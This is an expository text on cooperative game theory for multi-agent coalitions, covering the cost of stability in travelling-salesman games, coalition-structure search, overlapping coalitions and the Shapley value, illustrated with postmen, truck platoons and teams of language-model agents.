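The postmen's encounter has an empty core with only three players, who have six addresses between them. The core would still be empty if six postmen had one letter each on the same map. A round of 5 units can deliver the letters from any two of the original sacks, so the four owners of those letters would not accept a combined share of more than 5. There are three such groups of four, and each postman belongs to two of them, so all six together would accept at most 15/2 = 7.5 units of a round that takes 8.

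Deciding whether a particular travelling-salesman game has an empty core is NP-hard, so a sponsor may prefer a general limit on how much of the cost the players can cover together without giving any group a reason to leave. The remainder is called the cost of stability.

Besson Niebles and colleagues give a short argument that the players can always cover at least half the cost of the shortest round when distances are the same in both directions. The argument uses the cheapest network of roads that connects all the places to the depot. This network costs no more than the shortest round, because a round with one stretch removed still connects everything. It costs at least half as much, because walking every stretch of the network twice makes a round. Granot and Huberman proved in 1981 that the cost of such a network always has a stable division. Under that division, no group pays more than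 its own network would cost, and therefore no more than its own round would cost.

*On Traveling Salesman Games with Asymmetric Costs* (Toriello and Uhan, 2013) uses a closer approximation, the Held–Karp relaxation. A round must enter and leave each place once and must not split into separate loops, so it must also leave every group of places at least once. The relaxation keeps these requirements but lets the vehicle use a fraction of a road. The result is a linear program whose answer is never longer than the shortest real round.

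Solving the program also gives a price for each requirement, and the prices add up to the relaxed length. Each player pays for the requirements on entering and leaving its own place, and the members of a group share the price of the group's requirement however they like. The limits on these prices depend only on the lengths of the roads, so the same prices are valid for any smaller set of players. By the duality theorem behind the Bondareva–Shapley test, those players pay at most the relaxed length of their own round, which is no more than its real length. No group therefore gains by leaving, and the full coalition's payments cover the length of its round except for the difference between the real and relaxed lengths.

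The guarantee therefore depends on the integrality gap, the largest possible ratio of the real length to the relaxed length:

| Distances | Core never empty | Core can be empty | The gap lies between | Share of the cost that players can always cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same in both directions | Up to 5 players | 6 or more | 4/3 and just under 3/2 | At least 2/3 |
| May depend on direction | Up to 3 players | 4 or more | 2 and about 12.26 | At least about 8% |

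For two-way roads, a sponsor never needs to cover more than a third of the cost. In the postmen example, a postmaster who joins the lottery would never need more than a 1/3 chance of having to walk. The bound also holds when postmen have several letters each, because a postman's share can be the sum of the charges for his addresses. In the three-postmen encounter, the probability was only 1/16.

The upper bound of 3/2 on the integrality gap of the subtour LP dates from 1980. Karlin, Klein and Oveis Gharan were the first to lower it, by about 10⁻³⁶, in *A (Slightly) Improved Bound on the Integrality Gap of the Subtour LP* (2021). Gurvits, Klein and Leake increased the reduction to 2.18 × 10⁻³⁴, and *A Sharper Explicit Bound on the Subtour-LP Integrality Gap for Metric TSP* (2026) improves on that again. These improvements are too small to matter for planning postal routes.

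Proving the four-thirds conjecture, which holds that the gap is exactly 4/3, would matter more because it would cut the largest possible subsidy to a quarter of the cost. The subsidy limit couldn't go any lower, since Toriello and Uhan report that Faigle and colleagues found a family of games for which no better guarantee than three quarters of the cost is possible. The conjecture remains open in general, but Jin, Klein and Williamson (2026) report in *Maximum Entropy is a 10/7-Approximation Algorithm for the TSP* that earlier work had proved it for a special class of instances that includes examples with a gap of 4/3.

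The gap is much harder to bound when streets are one-way. When Toriello and Uhan wrote, the best limit still grew with the number of places, but they noted that any improvement would immediately apply to their division. Svensson, Tarnawski and Végh later found the first limit that doesn't grow, 506, and others lowered it to 22, 17 and 14.7. *A Common Improved Bound for Asymmetric TSP and Path TSP* (Hajiaghayi and Yun, 2026) lowered it to about 12.26. A sponsor who relied on this limit alone would have to budget for more than nine tenths of the cost.

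Practical cases should be far better, because the relaxed length is usually very close to the actual one. The method can also miss stable charges that cover the whole cost. In Toriello and Uhan's three-player example, the actual round costs 5 and the relaxed one 4.5. The method's charges cover only 4.5, although charges of 1, 2 and 2 are stable and cover the full 5.

Besson Niebles and colleagues began studying the subject because of an association of farmers who share a vehicle to deliver to a common client. Many of the farmers thought they would be better off delivering alone, and some thought certain members cost too much to serve. These complaints correspond to two kinds of core conditions, those for each farmer alone and those for each group that leaves out a single farmer. The semicore is the set of divisions that meet both kinds.

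Even the semicore can be empty, with the same minimum numbers of players as the core. When it is, the smallest subsidy that repairs it is

c(N) − (the sum over all members j of the cost of the round without j) ÷ (n − 1),

where c(N) is the cost of the full round and n the number of members. For the three postmen this gives 8 − 15/2 = 0.5, the same as the full cost of stability, because with three players the semicore leaves no group out. With twenty farmers, the formula needs the lengths of 21 rounds instead of more than a million. But ten of the twenty might still gain by leaving together, and the formula would not detect it.

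### Stable divisions without concavity

Some domains guarantee a stable division even though their games aren't convex. *Stable and fair benefit allocation in mixed-energy truck platooning* (Bai, Ru and colleagues, 2025) studies trucks with different owners that drive close together to reduce air resistance. The leader saves almost nothing, and the paper treats its saving as zero. Each follower saves money, and a fuel-powered follower saves more than an electric one, so the group saves the most when an electric truck leads, if it has one.

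Suppose a fuel-powered truck saves 10 by following and an electric truck saves 6. If an electric truck joins a single fuel-powered truck, it leads and the fuel-powered truck saves 10 by following. If another electric truck already leads, the newcomer follows and adds only 6. A truck can therefore add less to a larger group, so the game isn't convex. The three trucks still have a stable division of their total saving of 16, with 10 going to the fuel-powered truck and 3 to each electric one. The fuel-powered truck and either electric truck together receive 13, more than the 10 they could save as a pair, and the two electric trucks together receive 6, the same as they could save by themselves. Bai and colleagues prove that a platoon of this kind always has a stable division, although the Shapley value is guaranteed to be stable only under extra conditions.

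A game can also have a non-empty core because cooperation adds no value. *Reusing Spare Vehicle Computing Capacity* (2026) proves that the core is never empty in a game where vehicles run computing tasks for a network operator. The proof shows that the Bondareva–Shapley condition holds with equality, so the value of a group is the sum of what its members are worth separately. Nobody can gain by leaving or joining such a group.

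Belmonte, Conejo and colleagues (2001), in *A Stable and Feasible Payoff Division for Coalition Formation*, study a class of task oriented domains that arises from Internet transactions. They give a procedure that finds the best allocation of the tasks and a rule for dividing the resulting value, and they prove that the division lies in the core. The whole computation takes polynomial time in the number of agents. Concavity alone doesn't guarantee this. In a concave domain the agents can reach a core division by computing only n pooled costs, one for each agent that joins, but each of those costs may be hard to compute.

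## Which coalitions form when the whole group is not best?

The full coalition saves the most in every subadditive domain, provided that forming it costs nothing. The agents also need a way to transfer gains to one another so that they can share the saving in a way everyone accepts. If either condition fails, smaller groups can form even though every agent acts sensibly.

### When agents cannot pay one another

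In the Tileworld example, agent 1 and either of the other agents can save 12 steps by filling each other's holes, which takes 2 steps instead of 14. Agents 2 and 3 save nothing as a pair, and all three agents together save 17 steps.

With side payments, these agents could agree on a stable division. Agents 1 and 2 must receive at least 12 between them, which leaves at most 17 − 12 = 5 for agent 3. The same limit applies to agent 2, so agent 1 must receive at least 7. The division (7, 5, 5) gives agent 1 and either partner exactly the 12 they could save as a pair, and nobody gains by leaving. No other stable division gives agent 2 or agent 3 more.

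Without side payments, agent 1 prefers a pair, in which it saves 6 steps, to the joint plan, in which it saves 4. Its partner would also save 6, half a step less than in the full group, so only agent 1 gains by leaving. But agents 2 and 3 can save nothing without agent 1, which gives it the bargaining power to break up the full group. If agent 1 rejects the joint plan and offers one of them a pair, that agent does better to accept 6 than to risk saving nothing. The three agents then save 12 steps in total out of a possible 17.

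The postmen's lottery does not directly solve this problem, because it works only if every agent needs the same effort for the same tasks. In the Tileworld, agent 1 stands where it can fill both of the other holes with little effort, and a lottery that gave the work to agent 2 would waste that advantage.

### When cooperation costs something

Suppose the postmen on the ring road must talk before they can share letters, and that each line between two of them takes 2½ units of effort. A and B need one line, so their saving falls from 8 to 5½. All three need three lines if each talks directly to the others, so their saving falls from 12 to 4½. The best arrangement is now for A and B to work together while C walks alone. But if B passes messages between the other two, two lines are enough, and the full coalition saves 7 and is again the best arrangement.

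Eslami (2026), in *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems*, studies this trade-off for teams of AI agents built on language models, each with its own skills, such as planning, searching, coding or checking. Every agent that an operator activates uses computing time, and every link between two agents costs money, adds delay and can spread one agent's mistakes to the other. Five agents who all see one another's output need ten links, even for a task that one of them could do alone. Eslami writes the net value of a group C as

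U(C) = V(C) − (the sum of the activation costs of its members),

where V(C) is the expected quality of the result minus penalties for delay, for the risk of failure and for duplicated work.

The guarantee for convex games does not apply here. Eslami assumes that an agent's contribution never rises as the group grows, which is the opposite of convexity, because a second checker finds fewer errors than the first. A game can satisfy both conditions only if each agent adds the same amount to any group it joins, and then agents gain nothing by cooperating or by leaving.

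Eslami leaves open whether any other game of this kind has a stable division. A short argument shows that none does when all the agents form one group. If contributions shrink as a group grows, and an empty group is worth nothing, a group is never worth more than the sum of its members' separate values. But a stable division must give each member at least its separate value. Suppose a coder is worth 6 alone, a checker 3, and the two together 8. An operator who already runs the coder gains 2 by adding the checker, but a stable division of the team's 8 would have to give the two agents at least 9.

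The claim for 9 assumes that the coder and the checker could each sell a finished job after they split up. If there is one customer and one job, only one of them gets paid. The empty core is therefore a problem for agents with different owners and many customers, and much less of a problem for an operator who owns the whole team.

Eslami's router starts with an empty team and repeatedly adds the agent with the largest contribution, stopping when that contribution no longer exceeds the agent's activation cost. Eslami tested it in a simulation with eight agents, six skills and 500 random tasks. On average, the router achieved 99.5% of the best possible net value with about two agents per task, while activating all eight agents achieved 38.8%. The router chose the best team for 74% of the tasks.

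The simulation used random skill scores, with no language models, and Eslami acknowledges that its set-up favours small teams. The router did much worse when some pairs of agents were worth more together than their separate contributions suggested, and in the worst case it reached only 66% of the best value. It evaluates one agent at a time, so it misses agents that are useful only as a pair. Postmen are an extreme case, because one postman alone saves nothing, and a router that applied any penalty for adding the first would stop before adding anyone.

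### When the best joint plan is hard to find

Computing a plan can cost agents as much as communicating about it. *Coalitions among computationally bounded agents* (Sandholm and Lesser, 1997) studies agents that pay for computing time and must solve a hard planning problem, such as routing a fleet of vehicles. Finding the best route isn't worth the cost, so they compute only until the next improvement would cost more than it saves. A coalition's value therefore depends on its tasks, the price of computing, and how quickly its planning program improves its answer.

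Suppose two delivery firms each have a best route of length 100, and the best joint route has length 185. Merging would save 15 if they could find the best routes. But suppose that, at current computing prices, each firm can afford to find a route 2% longer than its best, while the larger joint problem leaves them 12% above the best joint route. They would then drive 204 separately and about 207 together. If computing became cheap enough to find a joint route 5% longer than the best, they would drive about 194 together, and merging would shorten the total distance.

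Merging can do harm when the firms cannot freely go back to their old separate routes. They learn that the joint route is poor only after they have paid to compute it, and if the vans have to leave at eight, there may be no time to plan both ways. If going back is free, merging never does harm, because the merged group can always use the old routes. This is the classical argument that almost all games are superadditive.

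Sandholm and Lesser, using routing data from five real dispatch centres, find that the cost of computing affects which coalition structure is best and whether it is stable. Sandholm and colleagues note that when nobody can predict how well a planning program will do, an agent may agree to join a coalition and then want to back out when the coalition's route turns out worse than expected.

### Searching for the best coalition structure

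Once the full coalition may not be the best, someone has to look for the coalition structure that is. The number of structures with exactly i coalitions follows a simple rule. Take one agent aside and arrange the others. The agent can either join one of i existing coalitions or become the i-th coalition by itself, so

S(a, i) = i × S(a − 1, i) + S(a − 1, i − 1),

where S(a, i) is the number of ways to divide a agents into i coalitions. For four agents, the counts are 1, 7, 6 and 1, a total of 15. For ten, the total is 115,975.

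| Agents | Coalitions | Coalition structures | Structures to search before any guarantee | Steps for dynamic programming, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 52 | 16 | 243 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 115,975 | 512 | 59,000 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 1.4 billion | 16,384 | 14 million |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 52 trillion | 524,288 | 3.5 billion |

Sandholm and colleagues showed that an agent must search at least 2ᵃ⁻¹ coalition structures, where *a* is the number of agents, before it can guarantee that the best one it has found is within any bound of the best possible. The only set of that size that suffices consists of the full coalition and every split of the agents into two groups. Every possible coalition appears in this set. If the search missed one, that coalition could be worth arbitrarily more than all the others, and no guarantee would hold.

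After this search, the best structure found is worth at least 1/a of the true best. The search covers every coalition, and the theorem assumes that none has a negative value, so no coalition is worth more than the best structure found. The true best structure contains at most a coalitions, so it is worth at most a times as much. For ten agents, this guarantees only a tenth of the best value.

Checking one more structure, the one in which every agent works alone, doubles the guarantee. The agents who work alone in the best structure are then together worth no more than the best structure seen so far. The remaining coalitions have at least two members each, so there are at most half as many of them as there are agents. For ten agents, the guarantee rises to a fifth of the best possible value, and searching another 795 structures, those with nine or eight coalitions, raises it to a third. Each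 later improvement requires searching more structures than the last. The practical advice is to start from the full coalition and consider ways of splitting it, although most people would start with separate agents and merge them.

Agents can share this search, but a self-interested agent may skip its part or hide a structure it dislikes. Sandholm and colleagues propose randomly picking one agent to repeat another's search. If it finds a better structure than the other agent reported, it collects a fine. Checking is worthwhile only if some agents cheat, so agents cheat and check with some probability. A larger fine makes cheating rarer. Nobody must be able to rig the random draw, so Sandholm and colleagues suggest using Zlotkin and Rosenschein's cryptographic protocol.

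Other methods find the true best structure without listing every one. Dynamic programming starts with the smallest groups and stores the best arrangement for each. For a larger group, it compares keeping the group whole with every way of splitting it in two, using the stored arrangement for each part. On the ring road, with three lines to pay for, the program would compare 4½ for the full coalition with 5½ for A and B together plus nothing for C. In each split, an agent is in one part, in the other or outside the group, so the work grows like 3ⁿ for n agents.

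*A Synergy Coalition Group based Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Coalition Formation* (Riley, Atkinson and colleagues, 2016) explains that dynamic programming gives no answer until it finishes. Tree search divides the coalition structures into regions and discards any region that cannot beat the best structure found so far. It can stop at any time with a usable answer, but in the worst case it takes about nⁿ steps. Some algorithms combine the two.

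Most of these programs do not address how the agents will share the value. Riley and colleagues extend dynamic programming to also find a division that minimizes the largest gain per member that any group could get by leaving. Their method checks only groups worth more than the combined value of their parts, however they are split. It can skip any other group because at least one of that group's parts would gain at least as much per member by leaving. For 18 agents with randomly drawn coalition values, the method needed about 60% as many value lookups as the original dynamic program, which does not find a division.

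### Sharing out the calculations

All these methods require the values of the coalitions, and computing each value may involve planning a route. If every agent computed the value of every coalition it could join, ten agents would do 5,120 calculations to find 1,023 values. *From Necklaces to Coalitions* (Payne and Riley, 2026) gives a way to divide the work so that the agents compute each value once and need not exchange messages to agree on who does what.

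Suppose five agents sit in a circle. Any two are either neighbours or have just one agent between them, so if each agent takes the pair it forms with the next agent and the pair it forms with the next but one, the five cover all ten pairs exactly once. For larger groups, the agents go through every pattern of gaps around the circle, and each applies the pattern starting from its own seat. Two patterns that differ only by a rotation would produce the same coalitions, so Payne and Riley list only one of them, just as mathematicians listing necklaces of black and white beads treat rotations of a necklace as the same.

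Some patterns repeat before they have gone all the way round. With six agents, taking every second seat gives only two different groups of three, too few for each agent to compute one. A rule based on the agents' numbers determines which agents compute them. In one version, any two agents' totals differ by at most one coalition. In the other, their counts for each coalition size differ by at most one.

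Under Payne and Riley's rule, an agent computes only the values of coalitions it could belong to. Rahwan and Jennings's earlier method, DCVC, may require an agent to evaluate a group it will never join. The agent has little reason to do this carefully and perhaps a reason to lie. DCVC assigns the calculations about two to six times faster, but Payne and Riley find that the difference hardly matters once computing a value takes a realistic amount of time. Their rule doesn't stop an agent from misreporting the values of its own coalitions, where it has more at stake.

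### Groups for tasks that need several agents

So far the agents have started with their own tasks and formed groups to save effort. In other settings the tasks come from outside, and some need more than one agent. *Methods for task allocation via agent coalition formation* (Shehory and Kraus, 1998) gives a method for matching such tasks to groups. Each agent has a certain amount of each ability, such as how much it can lift, and a group can do a task if its members' combined abilities meet the task's requirements.

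The agents first agree on a largest group size k, to keep the number of candidate groups manageable, and divide the candidates among themselves. Each agent calculates what its candidate groups could gain from the available tasks and announces the one with the highest gain per member. The best of the announced groups forms and takes its task. Its members and the task drop out, and the remaining agents update their figures and repeat the procedure until no worthwhile group is left. The agents can stop after any round and keep the groups already formed.

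Repeatedly picking the group with the highest value per member can miss the best arrangement, but it limits the loss. Suppose groups have at most k members, there are enough tasks to go round, and the rule picks two agents worth 6 together, or 3 each. This may rule out up to two groups of the ideal arrangement, one for each agent picked. Each of those groups was worth at most 3 per member, or 3k in all, since otherwise the rule would have picked it first. The choice therefore gains 6 and gives up at most 6k, so the rule achieves at least 1/k of the best possible value. The bound is better when agents may serve in several groups and the aim is to cover all the work at the lowest total cost. The same rule's total cost is then at most 1 + ½ + … + 1/k times the minimum, which is about 2.1 times when groups have up to four members.

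Sandholm and colleagues object that the size limit can rule out the best structure. If the most valuable task needs five agents and k is four, no permitted coalition can perform it.

Shehory and Kraus also assume that the agents want the largest total and will join whatever group the procedure selects, so an agent with a rare skill cannot hold out for a better offer. These assumptions are reasonable for robots with one owner. In *Forming Efficient Agent Groups for Completing Complex Tasks*, Manisterski, David and colleagues (2006) show the problems that arise when they do not hold. In their model, each task has a fixed payment that must go in full to the agents who do its parts, and no money can move between tasks.

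In one example, two tasks pay 500 and 12, and each has two parts. Agents 1 and 3 can do only the first part, and agents 2 and 4 only the second. Agents 1 and 2 each have a cost of 5 for their part of either task. Agents 3 and 4 each have a cost of 30 for their part of the large task and 10 for their part of the small one. The best allocation gives the large task to agents 1 and 2, for a net value of 490, and leaves agents 3 and 4 idle, because the small task would cost them 20 in total and pays only 12. An organiser who knows all the costs can find the best allocation quickly when there are few tasks. Manisterski and colleagues prove that if the agents keep their costs private, no protocol can always find the best allocation, leave no agent worse off and pay out exactly the fixed sums.

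### Stability inside a given structure

When smaller coalitions form, an agent can object both to its share and to how the agents are grouped. In 1974, Robert Aumann and Jacques Drèze separated these objections by taking the grouping as fixed. Each coalition divides exactly its own value among its members and cannot pay outsiders, but members may still cite what they could earn in other groups. The core then contains the divisions in which no set of agents, from one coalition or several, could do better by forming its own coalition.

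On the ring road with three lines to pay for, A and B save 5½ together and C saves nothing. Either A or B could save 1½ with C instead, so the core contains every split of the 5½ that gives A and B at least 1½ each. The full coalition has no stable division because it saves only 4½, less than A and B can save without C.

This is an instance of Aumann and Drèze's theorem that a structure can have a stable division only if no other structure has a higher total value. Airiau and Sen restate the theorem in *On the stability of an Optimal Coalition Structure*. Selfish agents who settle on a division in the core have therefore also found a structure with the highest total value, even if none of them was trying to.

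The best structure may still be unstable. Airiau and Sen describe five agents for whom, in the best structure, agent 1 works alone and earns 4, agents 2 and 3 earn 8 together, and agents 4 and 5 earn 10 together. Agent 1 could earn 10½ in a pair with any one of the others. If the pairs split their earnings evenly, the five agents get 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5, and agents 1 and 2 could earn 2½ more in total by forming their own pair. An uneven split doesn't help, because agents 2 and 3 would each need 6½ to resist agent 1's offer and they have only 8 between them.

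The kernel compares the threats of agents in the same coalition, so agent 1, which is alone, has no claim. Airiau and Sen propose comparing agents across the whole population and allowing payments between coalitions. An agent's strength is the largest excess of any group that contains it, and weaker agents pay stronger ones until all are equally strong or the weaker ones have only their stand-alone value left. In this example, if agents 2 to 5 each pay agent 1 half a unit, the gains become 6, 3½, 3½, 4½ and 4½. All five agents then have equal strength, and no group can gain more than 1 by leaving.

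Whether such payments make sense depends on why the coalition structure exists. If agent 1 works alone to raise the group's total, the others owe it something. But Aumann and Drèze also had other reasons in mind, such as laws that forbid the full coalition, agents that cannot communicate, and personal attachments that the game's numbers leave out. For example, academics may prefer to stay in their own country and use job offers from abroad only to negotiate their salary. A university in one country would hardly expect to compensate a professor in another for staying there.

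### Agents in several coalitions at once

In a coalition structure each agent belongs to only one group, which can waste effort. *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions* (Chalkiadakis, Elkind and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with three agents who have 2 units of time each, and tasks that each need 3 units and pay 1. If nobody may join two groups, only one task gets done, because the agents cannot form two separate groups with 3 units each. If one agent gives 1 unit to each of the others, the three complete two tasks. Here agents actually divide their time, whereas the part-time arrangements in the Bondareva–Shapley theorem were only a device for testing stability.

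Agents can divide their resources among projects in infinitely many ways, so nobody can list all the possible coalition structures. Stability is also harder to define, because an agent that leaves one project may still be working on another with the same partners. Whether it gains by leaving depends on how those partners react.

Chalkiadakis and colleagues illustrate this with two firms. Firm 1 has 4 units of resources and firm 2 has 6. A large project needs 5 units and pays 15, and a small one needs 4 units and pays 10. The firms carry out two large projects. In the first, firm 1 contributes 1 unit and receives 7, and firm 2 contributes 4 units and receives 8. In the second, firm 1 contributes 3 units and receives 8, and firm 2 contributes 2 units and receives 7. Each firm earns 15 in total.

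Suppose firm 2 moves its 4 units from the first project to a small project of its own, which pays 10. If firm 1 then ends all cooperation, firm 2 loses its 7 from the second project and is worse off than before. If firm 1 lets the second project continue, firm 2 earns 10 + 7 = 17 and should leave the first project. The agreement is therefore stable if partners respond to any breach by ending all cooperation, but not if they respond only in the affected project.

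The firms can protect themselves by changing who contributes what. If each divides its resources equally between the two projects, firm 1 has 2 units in each and firm 2 has 3. Neither firm would free enough resources by leaving one project to do even a small project alone. With payments of 3 and 12 in the first project and 12 and 3 in the second, each firm still earns 15, which is as much as firm 2 could earn alone and more than firm 1 could. The agreement now holds whether or not the partners punish a breach on both projects.

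## How can the gains be divided by a random order of joining?

If agents join one at a time and each receives the value it adds, the shares depend heavily on the order, and whoever joins first gets nothing. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging each agent's contribution over all possible orders. This average is called the Shapley value.

### How the Shapley value works

Suppose n agents join in a random order, with every order equally likely. The Shapley value of agent i is

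uᵢ = the sum, over all groups S without i, of w(S) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where w(S) = |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! is the probability that the agents ahead of i are exactly the members of S.

On the ring road, postman A adds nothing by joining first, 8 after B alone, 4 after C alone, and 8 by joining last. A has a 1/3 chance of being first, a 1/3 chance of being last, and a 1/6 chance of each of the other two positions, so A's average contribution is 8/6 + 4/6 + 8/3 = 4⅔. The same calculation gives 4⅔ to B and 2⅔ to C. The nucleolus gives A and B 5 each and C 2, so C gets slightly less.

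Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions, which *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) describes as capturing the fairness of a division:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to everything the full coalition saves.
- Symmetry: two agents who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Null player: an agent who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two games, each agent's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

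Additivity is less obviously about fairness than the others, but it makes the rule easy to apply when costs come in separate pieces. On the tree with a trunk road and three branches, each stretch of road can be treated as a separate game. All three postmen need the trunk, so by symmetry they share its 6 units equally. Only one postman uses each branch, so he bears all 2 of its units. Each postman therefore bears 2 + 2 = 4 units, instead of the 8 he would walk alone. In the fax domain, the same reasoning splits the charge for each city equally among the offices that have faxes to send there.

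Conitzer and Sandholm's *Computing Shapley Values, Manipulating Value Division Schemes, and Checking Core Membership* applies the additivity of the Shapley value to any game whose value is a sum of parts. If each part involves only a few agents, a program can find the agents' Shapley values in each part separately and add them. The computation for a part with k agents grows like 2ᵏ, regardless of the total number of agents. When the value doesn't split up this way, the formula requires the value of every possible group.

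### Why a lottery can always deliver it

An agent's contribution in a task domain is its stand-alone cost minus the extra cost its tasks add to the pool, and only the extra cost depends on the order. Zlotkin and Rosenschein state the result as

uᵢ = c(Tᵢ) − (the average cost that i's tasks add to the pool).

The added cost is never negative, because adding tasks never lowers a cost. In a subadditive domain, it is also at most c(Tᵢ), the agent's stand-alone cost. The Shapley value therefore lies between zero and c(Tᵢ), and a lottery over who does all the work can give the agent any expected cost in that range.

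Other ways of sharing the gains can fall outside this range. Suppose C's letter on the ring road were for b, one unit from the post office, instead of c. C would walk only 2 units alone, and the three postmen would save 8 + 8 + 2 − 8 = 10 together. An equal division would give C 3⅓, more than C's whole walk. C adds 2 units to the pooled round by joining first and nothing by joining later, so the average added distance is ⅔, and the Shapley value gives C 2 − ⅔ = 1⅓.

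The probabilities for the all-or-nothing deal follow directly:

pᵢ = (the average cost that i's tasks add) ÷ c(all tasks).

In every order, the added costs sum to the cost of the whole pool, so the probabilities sum to 1. For the original ring road, A and B each walk with probability 5/12 and C with probability 1/6.

Finding these averages directly means planning a round for every possible group.

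### Drawing one order instead of averaging them all

Zlotkin and Rosenschein's random permutation mechanism avoids averaging over every joining order. The agents draw one order at random and join in that order, and each agent gains what it adds when it joins. A lottery then picks one agent to do all the work. An agent's chance of being picked is the cost its tasks added divided by the cost of the whole pool.

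The mechanism needs only n costs: the cost of the first agent's tasks, of the first two agents' tasks together, and so on up to the full pool. With 20 postmen, that means planning 20 delivery rounds instead of more than a million.

Here are the results for the two three-postmen encounters when the order is 1, 2, 3:

| | Encounter with an empty core | Trunk road with three branches |
|---|---|---|
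| Cost added by postmen 1, 2 and 3 | 4, 1, 3 | 8, 2, 2 |
| Cost of the full round | 8 | 12 |
| Chance of walking it | 1/2, 1/8, 3/8 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Expected gain | 0, 3, 1 | 0, 6, 6 |
| Average gain over all orders | 1⅓ each | 4 each |

For example, postman 2 in the first encounter would walk 4 units alone. He now has a 1/8 chance of walking 8 units, so his expected walk is 1 unit, a gain of 3.

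Drawing a random order and then holding the lottery gives each agent exactly the same chance of doing the work as under the Shapley deal, so the agents don't need to calculate these chances. In both encounters, each postman is equally likely to be first, second or third, and his chance of walking averages 1/3 over the three places, which is also what the direct formula gives.

Some places in the order are still better than others. Joining first is always worst, because it gains an agent nothing. If the domain is concave, joining last is at least as good as joining earlier, because an agent's contribution never falls as the group grows. In the encounter with an empty core, which does not come from a concave domain, the second postman gains 3 and the last only 1, so the middle place is best.

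Agents therefore have a reason to try to influence the order. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that finding the position that maximises an agent's contribution is NP-complete, even when the value is a sum of parts that involve only three agents each. They suggest relying on this difficulty to deter manipulation, but it does not deter agents in a concave domain, where every agent knows without calculation that it should try to join last. The mechanism therefore needs a joint random draw that no group of agents can bias.

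### When would an agent want to leave?

The mechanism works in stages, and an arrangement that all agents accept at one stage may not appeal to one of them at the next. The table shows which agents would gain by leaving if the agreement were not yet binding.

| Moment | Encounter with an empty core | Trunk road with three branches |
|---|---|---|
| Before they draw the order | Each expects 1⅓. Any pair would gain ⅓ by leaving. | Each expects 4. Nobody would gain by leaving. |
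| After they draw the order 1, 2, 3 | Gains are 0, 3 and 1. Postmen 1 and 3 would gain 2 by leaving together. | Gains are 0, 6 and 6. Nobody would gain by leaving. |
| After the lottery picks who walks | The chosen postman walks 8 units instead of 4 and would gain 4 by leaving. | The chosen postman walks 12 units instead of 8 and would gain 4 by leaving. |

In a concave domain, the division is in the core both before and after the agents draw the order. But once postman 1 on the tree learns that he is first, he expects no gain from the deal and loses nothing by walking out. Without him, postmen 2 and 3 would save only 6 together instead of 12, so he could refuse to go on unless they draw again or give him a share. This can happen even though the division is in the core, because that only means no group would gain by leaving. The agents can prevent it by committing themselves before they draw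 the order.

As with any all-or-nothing deal, the agent chosen by the lottery has no selfish reason to carry it out. At best the agent is indifferent, like A on the ring road, who walks 8 units either way. An outside authority therefore has to enforce this last step, even in the most favourable domain.

If the agreement binds everyone before the draw, the only remaining question is whether any group would refuse to sign, which depends on whether the Shapley value is in the core.

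### How often is the Shapley value in the core?

The Shapley value is always in the core when the domain is concave, by Shapley's 1971 theorem. In other domains it can lie outside the core even when the core isn't empty. In the example with three lanes leading to a farm, the only stable division gives the farm's postman the whole saving of 4 and the three house postmen nothing. He adds 0, 2, 4 or 4 units by joining first, second, third or last, so his Shapley value is 2½, and the house postmen get ½ each. This division is unstable because he and any two house postmen together receive 3½ but could save 4 without the third.

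The Shapley value can be stable even without concavity. The platoon of one fuel-powered truck and two electric trucks is not a convex game. Its Shapley value gives 6⅔ to the fuel-powered truck and 4⅔ to each electric one. The fuel-powered truck and one electric truck then receive 11⅓, more than the 10 they could save as a pair, and the two electric trucks receive 9⅓, more than the 6 they could save. For larger platoons, Bai and colleagues give an exact test in which only the number of trucks of each kind in a group matters.

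In *Cooperative Integer Programming Games*, Lee, Hildebrand and Büyüktahtakın (2026) counted how often the Shapley value was stable in simulated games of 2 to 30 players. Each player had a budget to spend on any of 50 indivisible items with different prices and profits. Players in a coalition pooled their budgets, so they could afford more profitable combinations of items. For each game, a program searched for the most valuable way to divide the players into coalitions that each had a non-empty core.

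The program formed 146 coalitions of two or more players. The Shapley value was in the core for 118 of them (81%), but most of those 118 were pairs. The Shapley value splits a pair's extra earnings equally, so the split is always stable if the pair is worth forming.

| Members | Coalitions | Shapley value in the core |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 | 98 |
| 3 or 4 | 22 | 17 |
| 5 or 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 7 to 9 | 17 | 0 |

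Without the pairs, the Shapley value was stable for only 20 of 48 coalitions. Stability also depended on how much of its members' combined allowance a coalition could use for an item that several of them could buy. When it could use only half, coalitions usually stayed small, and the Shapley value was in the core for 100 of 102. When it could use the full allowance, coalitions grew larger, and the Shapley value was in the core for 18 of 44.

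The games weren't convex. Lee and colleagues explain why with an example of three players and one item that costs twice what each can afford. The second player to join makes the purchase possible and adds the item's full value, while the third adds nothing. In the empty-core encounter, most of the gain also goes to the second postman to join.

The failures were small, though, as no group could have gained more than 0.232% of its coalition's value by leaving. In one coalition of eight players worth 5,962, the Shapley value and the nucleolus differed by at most about 3 for any player. A small penalty for leaving would therefore have been enough to hold these coalitions together. The nucleolus was in the core in all 146 cases, which was guaranteed because the program accepted only coalitions with a non-empty core. For the same reason, the 81% probably overstates how often the Shapley value would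 be stable for a coalition picked without that test. Lee and colleagues also used only one random game for each combination of player count and pooling rule, so the counts for the larger coalitions are a rough guide.

### What if agents can wait their turn?

The random permutation mechanism assumes that agents accept whatever place they draw. Lim (2026), in *Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths*, studies what happens if they can refuse it. In the model, a random draw picks one of the agents who haven't joined yet. That agent can join at once and receive the value it adds, or let another agent go first and keep the chance to join later. Everyone must join eventually, so the agents decide only when to join.

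On the tree, a postman who accepts the first place gets nothing, but if he waits he gets 6 whether he ends up second or third. He will therefore refuse the first place, and so will the others. In the empty-core encounter, a postman who waits is equally likely to end up second and gain 3 or third and gain 1. He gains 2 on average, so he would also refuse the first place. Once somebody has joined, the next postman accepts immediately because the second place is worth more than the last.

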